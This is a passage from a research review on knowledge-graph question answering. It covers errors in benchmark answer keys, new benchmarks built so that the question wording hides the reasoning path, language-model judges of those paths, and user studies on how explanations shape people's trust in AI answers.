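Outdated answers like this one are common. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets by hand. They judged 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP items correct, 49.33% of 300 CWQ items, and 30% of 60 GrailQA items. Given the sample sizes, the true rates could plausibly be about 10 points higher or lower for WebQSP and 6 for CWQ. The low rate for GrailQA might explain some of the very low reasoning scores that Nguyen and colleagues found there.

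The faults they describe are of several kinds:

- **Wrong answers.** The key for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005.
- **Outdated answers.** The key for a question about the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- **Incomplete answers.** A question in another dataset asks for an American actress known for a film she starred in, and its key lists only Lindsay Lohan.
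- **Unclear or subjective questions.** WebQSP asks what George Wilson does for a living without indicating which George Wilson, and what to do in Atlanta with children.

(The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. It gives the rate for the film dataset MetaQA as 20% in one place and 25% in another.)

A WebQSP score measures agreement with the answer key, even where the key is wrong, so a system can score above 52% even if 48% of the test items are faulty. Graph-constrained reasoning scored 92.2% with GPT-4o-mini as the final reader. At that fault rate, it must have matched the key on at least 84% of the faulty items, even if it answered every sound question correctly.

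It could do so because it reads the same graph that the answer key came from. If Freebase still lists Humala as president, a system that follows Freebase will be marked correct, while a model that answers from more recent knowledge will be marked wrong. Comparisons of the same model with and without a graph are therefore somewhat biased in favour of the graph. The faults also make small differences between systems hard to interpret, because two percentage points on WebQSP is about 33 questions and around half of all the questions are faulty.

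Path scores have the same problem, because the reference paths come from the same queries as the answers. The reference path for the Andy Murray question presumably leads to a year, so a system that found where he first played would be marked wrong on both the path and the answer. Exact matching causes further errors. It would reject "Australian dollar" for a question about what the Australian dollar is called, because the answer key is "AUD".

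Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions from Wikidata. A language model starts with a small piece of the graph and expands it until it contains enough information for a question. The model then writes the question, the answer, the supporting triples and a database query, and a program runs the query to check the answer. Zhang and colleagues judged 96% of 300 sampled items accurate. Like GTSQA, the dataset records the evidence for each question, so researchers can score paths directly against it.

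### Questions that don't give the path away

Even with a correct key, a question's wording may make the path too easy to find. "Which films did the screenwriter of this film write?" practically lists the relations to follow. *HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) uses questions whose wording doesn't reveal the relations. One is "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" The path goes from Andrew to his father, his father's father, that man's medical condition, and then the class of hereditary disorders. A system that chooses one relation at a time may pick "father" for the first hop, but nothing in the question suggests picking it again for the second.

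The benchmark has 1,055 multiple-choice questions with Wikidata paths of two to six hops. Jo and Choi started with 85,320 paths. They gave GPT-5-mini a selection of these, asked it which could become short everyday questions, and had it write about 7,600 questions. They then reviewed the questions by hand and kept about one in seven.

They also removed questions with shortcuts. They rejected "What disease can thalidomide help with?", which had a three-hop path through a protein and its gene to multiple myeloma, because Wikidata also has a single triple stating that thalidomide treats multiple myeloma. That rule would also remove the question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, since one triple connects Gregory to "saint". An appendix describes the rule more narrowly, as covering only single triples with the same meaning as the path, and that version would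 keep the Gregory question. Neither version removes questions with shortcuts of two or more hops, such as the daughter path.

Jo and Choi made a second version that replaces the names of specific entities with codes such as E_0321, to test how much the models remembered. The relations and general categories stay readable. Without a graph, GPT-5-mini scored 66.6% on the original questions and 25.7% on the coded ones. Always choosing option b would have scored 26.0%, so without the names the model did no better than guessing.

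These are some of the results with GPT-5-mini. Path F1 compares the relations in the retrieved paths with those in the reference path.

| System | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, coded names | Path F1, all questions | Path F1, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 55.1% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 39.3% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 65.7% | 37.7% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| R2-KG | 66.6% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
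| TieredHolistic | 82.5% | 59.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |

TieredHolistic, one of two methods that Jo and Choi propose, shows the language model all the relation paths of a given length at once and lets it choose among whole paths. If the evidence is too weak, the method moves on to longer paths. R2-KG, an earlier system by the same group, can decline to answer.

Plan-on-Graph got almost two thirds of the original questions right, but even for those, its path F1 was only 44.7%. If the path scores are averages over the original questions, we can also work out the figure for its wrong answers, which is about 32%. Knowing that Plan-on-Graph had answered correctly would therefore reveal fairly little about whether it had found the path. The same calculation for TieredHolistic gives 78% for right answers and about 29% for wrong ones, a much closer link. (A link of this kind still isn't proof of dependence.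 Some questions may simply be easier in both respects.)

The search was also easier than it would be in practice. Each system searched a small graph made for the question, which always contained the reference path and had at most ten triples leading out of the starting entity. Showing a model every path is feasible in a graph of that size but not in all of Wikidata.

A more serious concern is that the reference paths may not justify their answers. For "Betaxolol hydrochloride can treat which disease?", the path goes from the drug to a protein it interacts with, to the gene for that protein, and then to arterial hypertension, which has a genetic association with the gene. Betaxolol does treat high blood pressure, but a path like this can't establish that a drug treats a disease, though it might suggest a treatment to a researcher. A drug can act on a protein without treating every disease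 associated with the protein's gene, and could even make one of them worse.

Another question asks whether changes in the gene MBNL1 affect men or women more severely. Its path links the gene to myotonic dystrophy, which Wikidata places under male reproductive system diseases, and the expected answer is men. But that classification doesn't show which sex is more severely affected. When Jo and Choi gave GPT-5-mini the reference paths along with the questions, it scored 97.9%, so the model can tell which option a path points to. A path can point to the expected answer without justifying it, so a system could have perfect path F1 on these questions and still give readers a weak argument.

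### Language models as judges

A judge that understood the question could accept the wedding path and reject the daughter path, which can't be done by counting matching relations. People can judge paths this way, but they are slow, so researchers often use a language model instead.

Nguyen and colleagues gave language models a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was a valid way to derive the answer. The invalid paths had swapped entities, had triples in the wrong order, or came from a different question. On CWQ, ChatGPT was right 89.9% of the time and Vicuna 92.8%. The baseline for comparison depends on the mix of valid and invalid paths. If every valid path came with one invalid path of each kind, a model that rejected every path would score 75%.

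The models had the most trouble detecting paths whose triples were out of order. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict made little difference when the prompt contained no worked examples, but with examples it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 87.1% to 80.2%.

The test also left out the most difficult case, an invalid path of true, connected triples that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. A model could do well by checking only that the facts are true, that they connect and that the last one contains the answer, and the daughter path would pass all three checks. In *Reward on Path*, GPT-4o often ranked another path above the reference, which suggests that such cases are much harder.

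A judge that can already answer the question may approve a path just because it ends in the expected answer, such as "Paris". Researchers could test for this by replacing names with codes, as in HiddenPathQA.

Models are also poor at checking their own work. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had models answer multi-hop questions from text passages, writing each step as a triple. When the models checked their own steps and revised those they marked as wrong, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.1%. A separate verifier trained for the task raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points over the best alternative.

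That is good evidence that a trained verifier can improve answers, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a good explanation. The verifier sorts errors into four categories: steps that loop or don't connect, entities or relations with no support in the passages, incorrect relations, and a wrong final answer. A spurious path whose steps all have support doesn't clearly fit any of them.

The setup also relies heavily on one language model, gpt-oss-120b, which filtered the test questions, helped produce the verifier's training examples and judged whether the final answers were correct. If it tends to accept a certain kind of mistake, the verifier could learn the same tendency and the evaluation might not reveal it. While filtering, it found no complete chain of supported triples for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Kwon and colleagues treat these questions as unverifiable,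 but the model may have failed to extract a triple that was there for some of them.

A model judge is most trustworthy when people have checked it on the mistakes it is supposed to catch. For path explanations, that check needs to include spurious and insufficient paths, not just swapped entities and shuffled triples.

### What explanations do for readers

A path can score well on all these measures and still be useless to the reader. Three experiments from 2026 tested how people use the material that accompanies a model's answer. Participants saw source texts or prose explanations rather than graph paths, so the results apply only indirectly to paths.

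Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that a model had extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

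| What participants saw | Time per correct judgment | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the two before it, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the kinds of mistake were very different. People who read the model's explanation accepted almost all the right answers and most of the wrong ones. They also reported more trust in the system that produced the answers.

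The instructions may have strengthened the effect. They told participants that the explanation came from a different AI that would check whether the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had prompted the model to justify whatever answer it was given, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to rely on the explanation.

Readers could likewise mistake a path for an independent check even if the system searched for it only after proposing the answer. But a path consists of recorded facts and contains no argument, which makes it more like the three paragraphs. This experiment doesn't show which of the two a path would resemble in its effect on readers.

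*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that participants would mostly be unable to solve. Each participant saw eight problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

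| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues state that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their table shows that false trust was highest for the answer alone. They suggest that participants who saw only an answer had little basis for judging it. The argument for the answer did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about 4 percentage points. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, that is about four judgments out of 100, which could easily be chance.

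Giving arguments on both sides worked best for wrong answers and also raised acceptance of right ones. The study is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits with showing readers a path to each serious rival answer instead of only the winning path.

Participants also said that 83.0% of the arguments in favour helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they were plausible but not faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Asking users whether a path helped them understand the system would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the answer depended on that path.

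*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people were given a claim, a model's verdict and its level of certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used, and participants rated these as the most useful source of information whether or not they had an explanation. Participants opened the documents less often when they had an explanation, but went back to them when it seemed weak. They also tried to work out how reliable each document was, even though the researchers had removed the source names.

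If readers of graph paths behave in the same way, they will want to know where each triple came from. Linking each triple to its source would let them check it.

Some research has examined graph paths themselves. For example, medical experts have evaluated path explanations from TxGNN, a model that predicts new uses for existing drugs. TxGNN is not a language model, though, and experts who know the biology may notice a weak link that other readers would miss.

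A test of path explanations in question answering could use the design of these experiments. Participants would see right and wrong answers, each with a grounded path, and would be unable to look up the facts elsewhere. Some of the right answers would come with a spurious path. If people accepted "Warsaw" as the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband because the path to it was true, the path would have misled them. If they rejected the daughter path even though "Paris" is correct, they would be reading the relations, as path explanations require.
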